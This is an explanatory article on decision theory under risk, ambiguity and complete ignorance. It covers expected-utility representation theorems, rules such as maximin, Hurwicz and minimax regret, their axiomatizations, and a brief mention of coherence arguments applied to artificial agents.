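# Decision axioms under ambiguity and ignorance, and whether coherence arguments constrain artificial agents

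## Preferences, probabilities and what a utility representation says

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, though in most of the literature it is a person. The orthodox answer is expected utility theory, which says that the agent should multiply the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. This requires probabilities, but often the agent has none, or has several candidates and no good way to choose between them. Theorists have proposed axioms for such cases, which are general conditions on preferences, but axioms that look reasonable individually turn out to conflict. Defenders of expected utility theory reply that an agent that drops the theory's axioms will end up losing something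 it values. Some AI safety researchers have used this argument to predict what advanced artificial agents will be like.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The philosopher Johanna Thoma introduces the basic set-up with someone deciding whether to live on a boat. How well that choice turns out depends largely on whether the boat is seaworthy.

| | The boat is sound | The boat is unsound |
|---|---|---|
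| Move to the boat | Undamaged life on the boat | Boat life with storm damage |
| Stay ashore | Life as usual | Life as usual |

The rows are acts, the options available to the agent. The columns are states, ways the world may be that the agent does not control, and exactly one of them is true. Each cell holds the outcome of an act in a state, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. This format goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage.

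### What the agent may know about the states

The same table can describe decisions made with very different amounts of information. Suppose the boatyard has records on many boats of this build, which show that 80 in every 100 were sound, and the agent has no reason to think this boat is unusual. Then the agent faces a decision under risk, which means that each state has a known probability, here 0.8 for sound and 0.2 for unsound.

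Suppose instead that several competent surveyors have looked at the hull and their estimates range from 0.6 to 0.9. This is ambiguity, or partial ignorance, because the agent's information fits more than one probability distribution over the states. Most practical decisions are probably closer to this than to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer who has excellent weather statistics for her region but still has to judge how far they apply to the particular day she plans to climb.

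Under complete ignorance, the agent has no information about how likely any state is. Real cases are hard to find, but Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) comes close with a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". You have never seen either word, and someone asks you how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites. If you use your ignorance to justify giving every possibility equal probability, the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. It is one half if you only distinguish true from false, but one quarter if you list four possibilities: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, the two never overlap, or they have no logical connection.

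Under deep uncertainty, probabilities are missing or disputed, and the list of states or outcomes may also be incomplete. Decision theorists call this incompleteness unawareness. For example, the harbour authority may be about to ban houseboats, and the table has no column for that. An agent can allow for such omissions only if it suspects that its table is incomplete, in which case it can at least ask how likely an unlisted state is and how bad it might be.

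Usage varies between authors. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty and used "uncertainty" for cases without given probabilities, so the word can cover ambiguity, complete ignorance and deep uncertainty.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference. Write x ≽ y when the agent takes x to be at least as preferable as y. For any two options there are two questions to ask, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x, and the pair of answers fixes how the agent relates them:

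- If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. (If the answers are the other way round, it strictly prefers y.)
- If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ~ y.
- If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between x and y.

Completeness is the axiom that of any two options at least one is at least as preferable as the other. It rules out gaps.

Whether an agent's preferences can have gaps depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choice behaviour. An agent facing two options always does something, if only by default, so on this view completeness holds automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and an agent can pick an option without having judged it at least as good as the other. For example, someone with a budget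 may have to choose between a programme that teaches two more people to read and one that enables two more people to live to sixty, and still have no view about which is better. Many hold that reason doesn't demand a view here, but most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other requirements.

Transitivity is the most important of these. It requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Because the axiom applies to weak preference, it also makes indifference transitive. If x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ≽ y and y ≽ z, so x ≽ z. Likewise, z ≽ y and y ≽ x, so z ≽ x. Therefore x ~ z.

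Quasi-transitivity is weaker than transitivity because it requires strict preference to be transitive but not indifference. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cares only about taste. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three. She is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but strictly prefers three to one, so her indifference is not transitive. For any number of lumps, she strictly prefers one cup to another exactly when it has at least two more lumps. This strict preference is transitive, because if x has at least two more lumps than y, and y at least two more than z, then x has at least four more than z. Her preferences are also complete, since she is indifferent between any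 two cups that differ by fewer than two lumps.

Gustafsson's own drinker also prefers less sugar when he can't taste a difference. So he strictly prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. This cycle of strict preferences violates quasi-transitivity as well as transitivity.

### The sweetening test

An agent that strictly prefers neither x nor y may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. We can't tell which by watching it choose between them, because it may pick arbitrarily in either case. The usual test is to improve x slightly to get x+, which the agent strictly prefers to x, and see whether it now strictly prefers x+ to y.

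If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one, however small, will make the agent prefer it. For example, if two envelopes each hold $100 and the left one gains a dollar, the agent will want the left one. The philosopher Joseph Raz made famous a different kind of choice, between a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist. Suppose a law firm offers $90,000, an orchestra offers $50,000, and the agent cannot rank the two. If the firm raises its offer to $90,500, the new offer is plainly better than the old one, but the agent will very likely still be unable to rank the two careers. If the agent had considered them exactly equal, the extra $500 should have decided the choice.

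Suppose the agent was indifferent between the original offers, x ~ y. The raise is an improvement, so x+ ≻ x. If strict preference carries across indifference, then x+ ≻ y. But the agent does not strictly prefer x+ to y, so it was not indifferent between x and y and instead has a preferential gap.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, proved that the test establishes a gap between x and y precisely when strict preference carries across indifference among the three options. Transitivity of weak preference guarantees this. From x+ ≻ x and x ~ y we get x+ ≽ y. If y ≽ x+ held too, then x ≽ y ≽ x+ would give x ≽ x+, which contradicts x+ ≻ x, so x+ ≻ y. Quasi-transitivity does not guarantee it. The drinker who cares only about taste is a counterexample when x is one lump, x+ is three lumps and y is two. She strictly prefers x+ to x and has no strict preference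 between either of them and y. Her answers have the same pattern as the undecided lawyer's, although her preferences have no gaps.

So an agent that stays undecided after a sweetening may have a gap, or it may have complete preferences with intransitive indifference, and the test alone cannot distinguish the two. An assumption weaker than transitivity restores part of the conclusion. Suppose the agent's weak preferences never form a loop that contains a strict preference, such as the drinker's loop (one lump ≽ two ≽ three ≻ one). Then, as van Hees and colleagues show, there must be a gap somewhere among x, x+ and y, though it may lie between x+ and y rather than between x and y.

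### From preferences to utilities

If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, one can number the options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. These numbers record only the order, so averaging them makes no sense. For example, an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the options but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the two gambles.

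John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got numbers that one can average, in 1944, by letting the agent rank lotteries, that is, options that yield outcomes with given probabilities. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness, for all lotteries.
- Transitivity, for all lotteries.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. For any Z and any p with 0 < p < 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.
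- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1−p)Z.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem: an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o),

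where L(o) is the probability that L gives to outcome o and the sums run over all outcomes. The function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so au + b, with a positive, does as well as u.

The boat example shows where utility numbers come from. Let undamaged life on the boat be the agent's best outcome, with utility 1, and storm damage its worst, with utility 0. Continuity implies that some lottery between these two outcomes is exactly as good as life as usual. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of the best outcome, life as usual has utility 3/4. Now consider a coin toss between undamaged boat life and life as usual. Independence allows us to replace life as usual with its matching lottery, so the toss becomes a single lottery with a chance of 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8 of the best outcome, which is also its expected utility. We can reduce every lottery in this way to some chance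 of the best outcome, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

For an agent with these utilities, the expected utility of moving to the boat equals the probability that the boat is sound, and the expected utility of staying is 3/4. Moving is therefore better at the yard's figure of 0.8. The surveyors' range doesn't determine which option is better, because moving is better at 0.9 and staying is better at 0.6. Models of ambiguity begin by representing such a range as a set of priors, which contains all the probability distributions that the agent treats as compatible with its information.

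### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derives them from preferences along with the utilities. His agent ranks acts, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, even one the agent could not actually carry out. The boat example has two states and three outcomes, so there are nine acts. Only two are available to the agent, and one of the other seven yields storm damage even when the boat is sound.

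Savage's axioms are as follows. The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive. States in which two acts have the same outcome do not affect how the agent ranks those acts (the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence). How good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Which of two events the agent prefers to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The agent is not indifferent between everything. Finally, for any strict preference, the states can be divided into events so improbable that changing the outcome on any one of them does not overturn that preference. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is exactly one probability function over the states, and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

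We can derive a probability from an agent's preferences between bets. For example, the agent might choose between a bet that wins a prize if the boat is sound and one that wins the same prize if a coin it considers fair lands heads at least once in two tosses. If it prefers to bet on the boat, it is treating the boat's soundness as more than 75% likely. Longer runs of tosses allow finer comparisons, which narrow the range towards a single number.

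An agent that obeys Savage's axioms therefore acts as though it had one precise probability for every event, including the event that all cydophines are abordites. Its choices don't distinguish risk from ambiguity. Gilboa and colleagues regard that as a reason to doubt the axioms. An agent can consistently pick 72.3% for the cydophines, but they think it irrational to act on a number that no evidence supports. In their view, rational beliefs must be grounded in evidence as well as coherent. They would consider giving up completeness and the sure-thing principle.

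### Representation theorems and coherence arguments

Savage's theorem and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem are both representation theorems, which show that preferences satisfying a list of axioms can be described as maximizing the value of a formula. This implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities derived in Savage's theorem need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might fit its psychology better.

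A representation theorem also doesn't give anyone a reason to satisfy the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a case in the 1950s that illustrates this. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 tickets for $2,400 and one ticket for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, where all the remaining tickets pay nothing. With u($0) set to 0, expected utility requires 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) for the first preference and the reverse for the second. So these people violate independence, and no utility function for money fits their choices. The proof doesn't establish that they have made a mistake. Someone who thinks they have chosen sensibly can accept it and reject independence.

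A coherence argument tries to give a reason to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It aims to show that an agent who violates an axiom will follow, or risks following, a dominated strategy, meaning a plan or series of choices that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available one. The best-known examples are money pumps, in which a series of trades leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free, and Dutch books, in which the agent accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

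The representation theorem and the argument from exploitation are easy to confuse, partly because of their names. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as a classical "coherence theorem", but its statement doesn't mention trades, bets or losses. Levine later gives a separate reason to expect agents to look like utility maximizers, which is that agents with exploitable preferences lose out. That reason needs further assumptions about which trades the agent is offered and how it plans for them. *Money-Pump Arguments* separates the two questions. Gustafsson takes it as known that the axioms lead to expected utility and asks whether rationality requires them. He claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

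## Rules for choosing under complete ignorance and the axioms that pick them out

Savage's axioms would require agents with no information about the states to act on invented probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for agents that do not want to do this. The rules need only the table of acts, states and outcomes, but they often select different acts, so theorists have looked for axioms that would favour one rule over the others.

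### Four rules

Suppose there are n states, and write u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that act a yields in state s.

- The Laplace rule ranks acts by their average utility, (1/n) Σ u(a, s), where the sum runs over the states. This amounts to treating the states as equally probable, as the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774.
- The maximin rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks acts by their worst outcome, min u(a, s).
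- The Hurwicz rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks acts by α·max u(a, s) + (1 − α)·min u(a, s). The number α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses the agent's optimism. At α = 0 the rule is the same as maximin. (Some authors attach α to the worst outcome instead.)
- The minimax-regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, ranks acts by their largest regret. The regret of a in s is max u(b, s) − u(a, s), where b ranges over the available acts. It is the utility the agent gives up in that state by not having chosen the best available act. The smaller an act's largest regret, the better the act.

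Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, compares the rules with an example in which an investor must pick a stock without knowing which of three economic scenarios will occur. With α set to 0.6, the investor picks a different stock (in bold) under each of the four rules.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average (Laplace) | Worst (maximin) | Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | Largest regret |
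|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 28.3 | **23** | 31.4 | 71 |
| B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 2 | 42.8 | **26** |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 33.7 | 1 | **58.0** | 45 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 | **41.0** | 22 | 54.4 | 27 |

B's regret in each scenario is how far it falls short of the best stock. That is 0 in scenario 1, where B is the best, 96 − 70 = 26 in scenario 2, and 25 − 2 = 23 in scenario 3, so B's largest regret is 26.

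The Hurwicz rule's choice depends on α. At α = 0.5 it favours D over C, by 49 to 48.5. No value of α makes it choose B, because D's best and worst outcomes are both better than B's.

### Two axioms that express ignorance

According to the symmetry axiom, if an agent has no information about the states, it should not matter which state is which. Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) formulates this as a requirement to be indifferent between two acts if swapping the outcomes of two states turns one act into the other. For example, the agent must be indifferent between (8, 2) and (2, 8), where the numbers are the utilities in the two states. An agent that preferred (8, 2) would be treating the first state as more likely. All four rules satisfy symmetry.

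Duplicate-state invariance requires that splitting a state into two with identical outcomes does not change the ranking of acts. The idea is that a list of states is only one way of describing the possibilities, and an ignorant agent has no reason to think that dividing a possibility into more states makes it more likely. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, regard this freedom from a fixed list of states as the most important difference between their approach and theories based on subjective probability. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any other.

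The Laplace rule violates it. Gustafsson's example has two acts and two states:

| | S₁ | S₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Second act | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Now split S₂ into two states, S₂′ and S₂″:

| | S₁ | S₂′ | S₂″ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second act | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The ranking reverses, although only the description has changed. Denœux does the same in the investor example by splitting scenario 1 according to whether there is life on Mars. The averages of the four stocks become 30.5, 42.5, 26.25 and 36.25, so the Laplace rule now picks B instead of D. If the investor then learned that Mars is lifeless, the rule would pick D again.

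Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, argues that the Laplace rule is still correct because it follows from independence. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the earlier acts, (8, 2) or (2, 8), the agent gets. Since the agent is indifferent between the two acts, independence implies that the coin toss is as good as (8, 2). But the toss gives an even chance of 8 and 2 whichever state is true, so the agent must value (8, 2) as much as a known 50% chance of each outcome. With n states, the same argument works by rotating the outcomes through all n positions and using a fair n-sided die.

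However, this argument only works for a given list of states. It gives S₁ a probability of 1/2 when the list is S₁ and S₂, but 1/3 when the list is S₁, S₂′ and S₂″. Sinn also considers trees of cases and subcases, in which the agent divides probability equally at every fork. If S₂′ and S₂″ are subcases of S₂, each gets 1/4, and the averages stay at 5 and 4. This solves the problem in the life on Mars example, but it requires the agent to know which divisions are basic. In the cydophines example, the agent has no basis for deciding whether to start with two possibilities or four.

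### The Arrow-Hurwicz theorem

Arrow and Hurwicz asked which rules treat the list of states as arbitrary. They used four axioms, which apply to the set of acts that an agent would choose from a given menu of available acts:

- Menu consistency: if some acts become unavailable, but at least one act that the agent would have chosen remains, the agent chooses exactly those of its original choices that remain.
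- Symmetry: relabelling the acts and the states does not affect which acts the agent chooses.
- Duplicate-state invariance: if two states have the same outcome as each other for every act, deleting one of them does not affect which acts the agent chooses.
- Weak dominance: if the agent would choose an act, and another available act is at least as good in every state, the agent would choose that one too.

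For a given list of states, menu consistency implies that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of acts that is the same for every menu. This alone excludes minimax regret and any rule with intransitive indifference.

By the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem, a rule satisfies the four axioms if and only if it meets two conditions. It must rank each act solely by the pair (M, m), where M is the utility of the act's best outcome and m is the utility of its worst, and raising M or m must never make an act worse.

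Stock D, with payoffs (22, 76, 25), shows why outcomes between the best and the worst cannot matter.

1. Start with only two states and the acts (76, 22) and (22, 76). By symmetry, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. Split the second state in two. The acts become (76, 22, 22) and (22, 76, 76), and by duplicate-state invariance the agent is still indifferent.
3. Swap the first and last outcomes of (22, 76, 76) to get (76, 76, 22). By symmetry this is just as good, so by transitivity (76, 22, 22) is exactly as good as (76, 76, 22).
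4. Rearrange D's payoffs as (76, 25, 22), which is as good as D by symmetry. By weak dominance, this act is at least as good as (76, 22, 22) and no better than (76, 76, 22). Those two are equally good, so D is exactly as good as either.

The 25 could therefore have been any number from 22 to 76. With more states, the same argument works if we split the second state into more parts in step 2. The argument also shows where the trouble with strict dominance begins, since that axiom would require the agent to strictly prefer (76, 76, 22) to (76, 22, 22).

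We can now use weak dominance to compare two acts with different extremes. D is as good as (76, 22, 22), and B is as good as (70, 2, 2), so D must be at least as good as B.

If one act yields 100 in 99 states and 0 in the remaining state, and another yields 0 in 99 states and 100 in the remaining state, the theorem's axioms require the agent to be indifferent between them. Many people will find this hard to accept, probably because we assume that 99 states are together more probable than one. An agent that has this information, even roughly, is not completely ignorant. The theorem is therefore a plausible account of complete ignorance, but it may apply to very few real decisions.

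### Acts without states

Sometimes an agent can say what an act might lead to but cannot list the states that would produce each result. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, model this by treating an act only as a set of possible consequences. They keep menu consistency and replace the other axioms with a single one, which applies when every consequence of one act is at least as good as every consequence of another. The axiom requires that the first act remain at least as good as the second when the same consequence is added to both.

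These two axioms also imply that only the best and worst consequences matter. For example, they imply that {1, 3, 5} and {1, 5} are equally good, where higher numbers stand for better consequences. The set {5} is at least as good as {3, 5}, and adding 1 to both shows that {1, 5} is at least as good as {1, 3, 5}. Likewise, {1, 3} is at least as good as {1}, and adding 5 to both shows that {1, 3, 5} is at least as good as {1, 5}.

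A set of consequences does not record how many states lead to each one, so splitting states can't affect it. But it also omits information that the agent may want to use. If act a is better than act b in every state, that is a strong reason to choose a, but we can't express that reason without referring to states.

### Axioms for each rule

The Arrow-Hurwicz theorem does not settle how an agent should weigh the best outcome against the worst. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early axiomatic study of rules for ignorance, and Maskin restates Milnor's results for three of the four rules. All three characterizations include menu consistency, symmetry and dominance in every state. This dominance axiom rules out an act if another available act is better in every state. It is weaker than strict dominance, which also rules out an act if another is better in only one state and equal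 in the rest.

Adding column linearity gives the Laplace rule. This axiom says that if every act's utility in one state rises by the same amount, the agent's choice stays the same. The justification is that the agent receives the increase in that state whatever it does. For example, subtracting 5 in the first state and 2 in the second turns (8, 2) and (5, 5) into (3, 0) and (0, 3). The agent is indifferent between these by symmetry, so it is also indifferent between (8, 2) and (5, 5). In the same way, (1, 7) is as good as (4, 4). Since (5, 5) is better than (4, 4) in every state, the agent strictly prefers (8, 2) to (1, 7), which is the Laplace ranking.

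The Hurwicz rule follows from adding duplicate-state invariance, continuity and linearity to the shared axioms. Continuity means that if the agent would choose an act in each of a series of problems whose utilities approach some limit, it would also choose that act in the limiting problem. Linearity means that changing the zero and unit of the utility scale does not affect the choice. By continuity, the agent finds some guaranteed utility α exactly as good as an act with best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0. By linearity, an act with best outcome M and worst outcome m is then as good as a guaranteed m + α(M − m), which is the Hurwicz formula.

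Replacing linearity with an axiom that Milnor called convexity, which favours hedging, gives maximin. Under convexity, if the agent would choose either of two acts, and a third available act lies halfway between them in every state, the agent would choose the third act too. For example, (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are equally good by symmetry, so the act halfway between them, (0, 4, 4), must be at least as good as they are. Its worst outcome is still 0, but its best is only 4. Repeating the step lowers the best outcome to 2, then 1, and so on. By continuity, a certain 0 is at least as good as (0, 0, 8), so the agent gives the best outcome no weight.

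A similar argument yields minimax regret from a weaker form of menu consistency, which requires only that the ranking of the old acts stay the same when we add an act that does not raise the highest utility available in any state. We keep the other axioms for maximin and add column linearity, which lets us subtract from the utilities in each state the highest one available there. Each number in the table is then the negative of a regret, and the highest number in each state is 0. Adding acts with no positive numbers does not change the ranking, so the agent has a single ranking of all such acts, and the argument for maximin applies to it. Maximizing the lowest of these numbers is the same as minimizing the largest regret.

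The economist Jörg Stoye gave a modern axiomatization of minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on it and retains his weakened axiom for added options. The axiom applies when, in every state, some old option is still among the best after the new ones are added. The additions must then either leave the agent's choice among the old options unchanged or lead it to choose only new ones. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares Stoye's axioms with those for other rules. Expected utility satisfies both independence and menu consistency. Minimax regret satisfies independence, provided that one mixes the whole menu with the third option, but it violates menu consistency. Maximin satisfies menu consistency but violates independence.

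The following table shows which of the four rules satisfies which axiom. For the Hurwicz rule, α lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive ranking within each menu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menu consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate-state invariance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
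| Dominance in every state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict dominance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Column linearity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Laplace's rule violates only duplicate-state invariance, so the case against it depends almost entirely on whether a list of states can be arbitrary. Maximin violates strict dominance because it ranks (1, 5) and (1, 3) equally.

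Maskin also objects that these results assume outcomes have von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Those utilities come from preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, which seems odd in a theory for agents without probabilities. Maskin therefore drops the assumption and requires that the choice depend only on how the outcomes are ranked, not on how far apart they are. Convexity no longer makes sense in that setting, so Maskin replaces it with weak pessimism, which requires only that the agent at least once choose an act whose best outcome is worse than the best outcome of an act it rejects.

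This implies maximin when combined with menu consistency, symmetry, duplicate-state invariance, dominance in every state and continuity. If the agent chooses an act whose best outcome is worse than the alternative's, that act's worst outcome must be better. Since only the order of outcomes matters, the agent must make the same choice in every case with this pattern. For example, it must prefer an act with outcomes between 1 and 2 to an act with outcomes between 0 and 1,000,000. An agent that ignores the distances between outcomes must therefore be either completely pessimistic or not pessimistic at all.

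Maskin also characterizes leximin, a refinement of maximin that satisfies strict dominance. Leximin compares the worst outcomes of two acts, then their second-worst outcomes if the worst are equal, and so on. It prefers (1, 5) to (4, 1) because both acts have a worst outcome of 1, and 5 is better than 4. If we duplicate the first state, the acts become (1, 1, 5) and (4, 4, 1), and leximin prefers the second act because its second-worst outcome is 4 rather than 1. So leximin violates duplicate-state invariance. Maskin's characterization uses a weaker version of that axiom, which applies only when no outcome of one act is exactly as good as any outcome of another. Then the worst outcomes of different acts are never tied, so leximin agrees with maximin.

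### How an added option changes a minimax-regret choice

Regret compares an act with the other available acts, so a new act can change the ranking of the old ones. Denœux adds a fifth stock, which pays (0, 100, 0), to the investor's menu. The best payoff in scenario 2 rises from 96 to 100, so B's largest regret rises from 26 to 30. D's largest regret occurs in scenario 1 and stays at 27. The investor therefore switches from B to D, even though the new stock is a poor choice, with a largest regret of 49.

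*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a suitable new option can turn any option that is best in at least one scenario into the minimax-regret choice. In the investor's case, this can be done for any of the four original stocks, even A, which is not the best in any scenario.

| Payoffs of the added stock | Largest regret of A | of B | of C | of D | of the added stock | Choice |
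|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 71 | 26 | 45 | 27 | – | B |
| (0, 100, 0) | 75 | 30 | 45 | 27 | 49 | D |
| (0, 130, 0) | 105 | 60 | 45 | 54 | 49 | C |
| (100, 0, 80) | 71 | 78 | 96 | 78 | 96 | A |

The investor never buys the added stock, and its presence on the menu gives no information about which scenario will occur. Therefore, someone who controls which options appear on the menu can steer an agent that minimizes regret, and no single ranking of acts can describe such an agent. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) uses choice functions instead, which specify what the agent would choose from each menu.

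Sinn finds this dependence on other options unconvincing. Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the dependence is limited. Gulko and Leung (2018) observe in *Maximin Safety* that adding a dominated option never changes anyone's regrets. Someone choosing between one $10 lottery ticket and two $5 tickets should not care that they could also burn the money, and under minimax regret that option doesn't affect their choice.

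People are sometimes less consistent than that. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of 106 people preferred a good pen to $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another 115 people an ugly pen as well, 46% took the good pen. Minimax regret cannot explain this, because the ugly pen is worse than the good one in every respect. So defenders of the rule can't justify its menu dependence as a model of this habit, and need some other argument for it.

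### The defence from partial identification

Econometricians have offered such an argument. They often study partially identified quantities, which even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow down to a range. Missing data is a simple cause. Suppose that 50% of patients on a standard treatment recover, 40% do not, and the results of the other 10% are missing. If we know nothing about why they are missing, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 50% to 60%. If 40% of patients on a new treatment recover, 10% do not, and the other half of the results are missing, the range is 40% to 90%. Larger trials with the same share of missing results would not narrow either range.

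Dominance is little help in such cases. A rule for turning data into a decision is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) studies a setting with normally distributed data in which every decision rule is admissible whenever there is partial identification, so choosing among rules requires a further criterion.

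Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends minimax regret to planners who find no probability distribution over the states credible. In the example, maximin would choose the standard treatment, since its worst outcome is 0.5 and the new treatment's is 0.4. But the standard treatment could be worse than the new one by as much as 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while the new one could be worse by at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If everyone must get the same treatment, minimax regret therefore chooses the new one. Manski argues that maximin depends only on how badly an act may turn out, whereas regret measures how much worse the outcome may be because the planner doesn't know the true state.

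If the planner can divide the patients, the minimax-regret choice is to give the new treatment to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, of them. The average loss is then at most about 0.13, whichever treatment is better. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

Manski also prefers regret to the usual practice of choosing treatments by hypothesis tests. Those tests typically allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Nothing in the theory of testing justifies this difference, and the tests ignore how much harm each mistake would do. With two treatments, the regret of a decision rule in a given state is the probability that it picks the worse one multiplied by the resulting loss, and the same formula applies to both kinds of mistake.

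These are good reasons to care about regret when the menu is fixed, but they don't remove the problem of menu dependence. Suppose a third treatment becomes available, and we know only that at least 5% of patients do not recover with it, so its recovery rate lies between 0 and 0.95. The largest regret is now 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for the standard treatment, 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 for the new one, and 0.9 for the third. So a planner who must give everyone the same treatment returns to the standard one, although its information about the standard and new treatments has not changed.

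Manski might reply that violating an axiom is not in itself a mistake. He judges decision criteria by their consequences for welfare, and he takes axiomatic theorems to interpret choices rather than prescribe them. A defender could add that the third treatment raises the welfare the planner may be missing. That explains why the regrets change, but it is harder to see why patients would now be better off with the standard treatment than with the new one. Manski himself claims only that when no option dominates the others, a planner who uses the rule can call its choice reasonable but not optimal.

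## Why the axioms for ignorance cannot all hold

None of the classical rules for complete ignorance satisfies both duplicate-state invariance and strict dominance. Gustafsson proved that no rule can satisfy both together with three other axioms that look just as reasonable. He uses the result to defend the Laplace rule against the objection that it depends on how we divide up the states.

### The theorem and its proof

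Gustafsson's theorem is that no rule can satisfy symmetry, duplicate-state invariance, strict dominance, transitivity and independence of added options together. Only the last axiom is new here, and it is the counterpart of menu consistency for rankings. It requires that whether the agent finds one act at least as preferable as another does not depend on which other acts are available.

The proof needs only three acts and three states, and it uses symmetry only for menus of two acts.

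| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Start with two states and the acts (2, 1) and (1, 2). By symmetry, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. Split the second state in two. The acts become A and B, so by duplicate-state invariance A ~ B.
3. Now suppose that only B and C are available. Swapping the outcomes of S₁ and S₃ turns B into C, so by symmetry B ~ C.
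4. By independence of added options, A ~ B and B ~ C both still hold when all three acts are available.
5. By transitivity, A ~ C.
6. But C is as good as A in S₁ and S₃ and better in S₂, so by strict dominance C ≻ A. This contradicts step 5.

The numbers 2 and 1 can stand for any two outcomes where the agent prefers one to the other, so the theorem doesn't depend on von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Maskin thought such utilities were out of place in a theory without probabilities.

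The contradiction depends on the strength of the dominance axiom. If we require only that an act be preferred when it is better in every state, the Hurwicz rule satisfies all five conditions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reaches the same contradiction from the axioms behind the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem. Those axioms imply that A and C are equally good, so slightly strengthening dominance makes them inconsistent.

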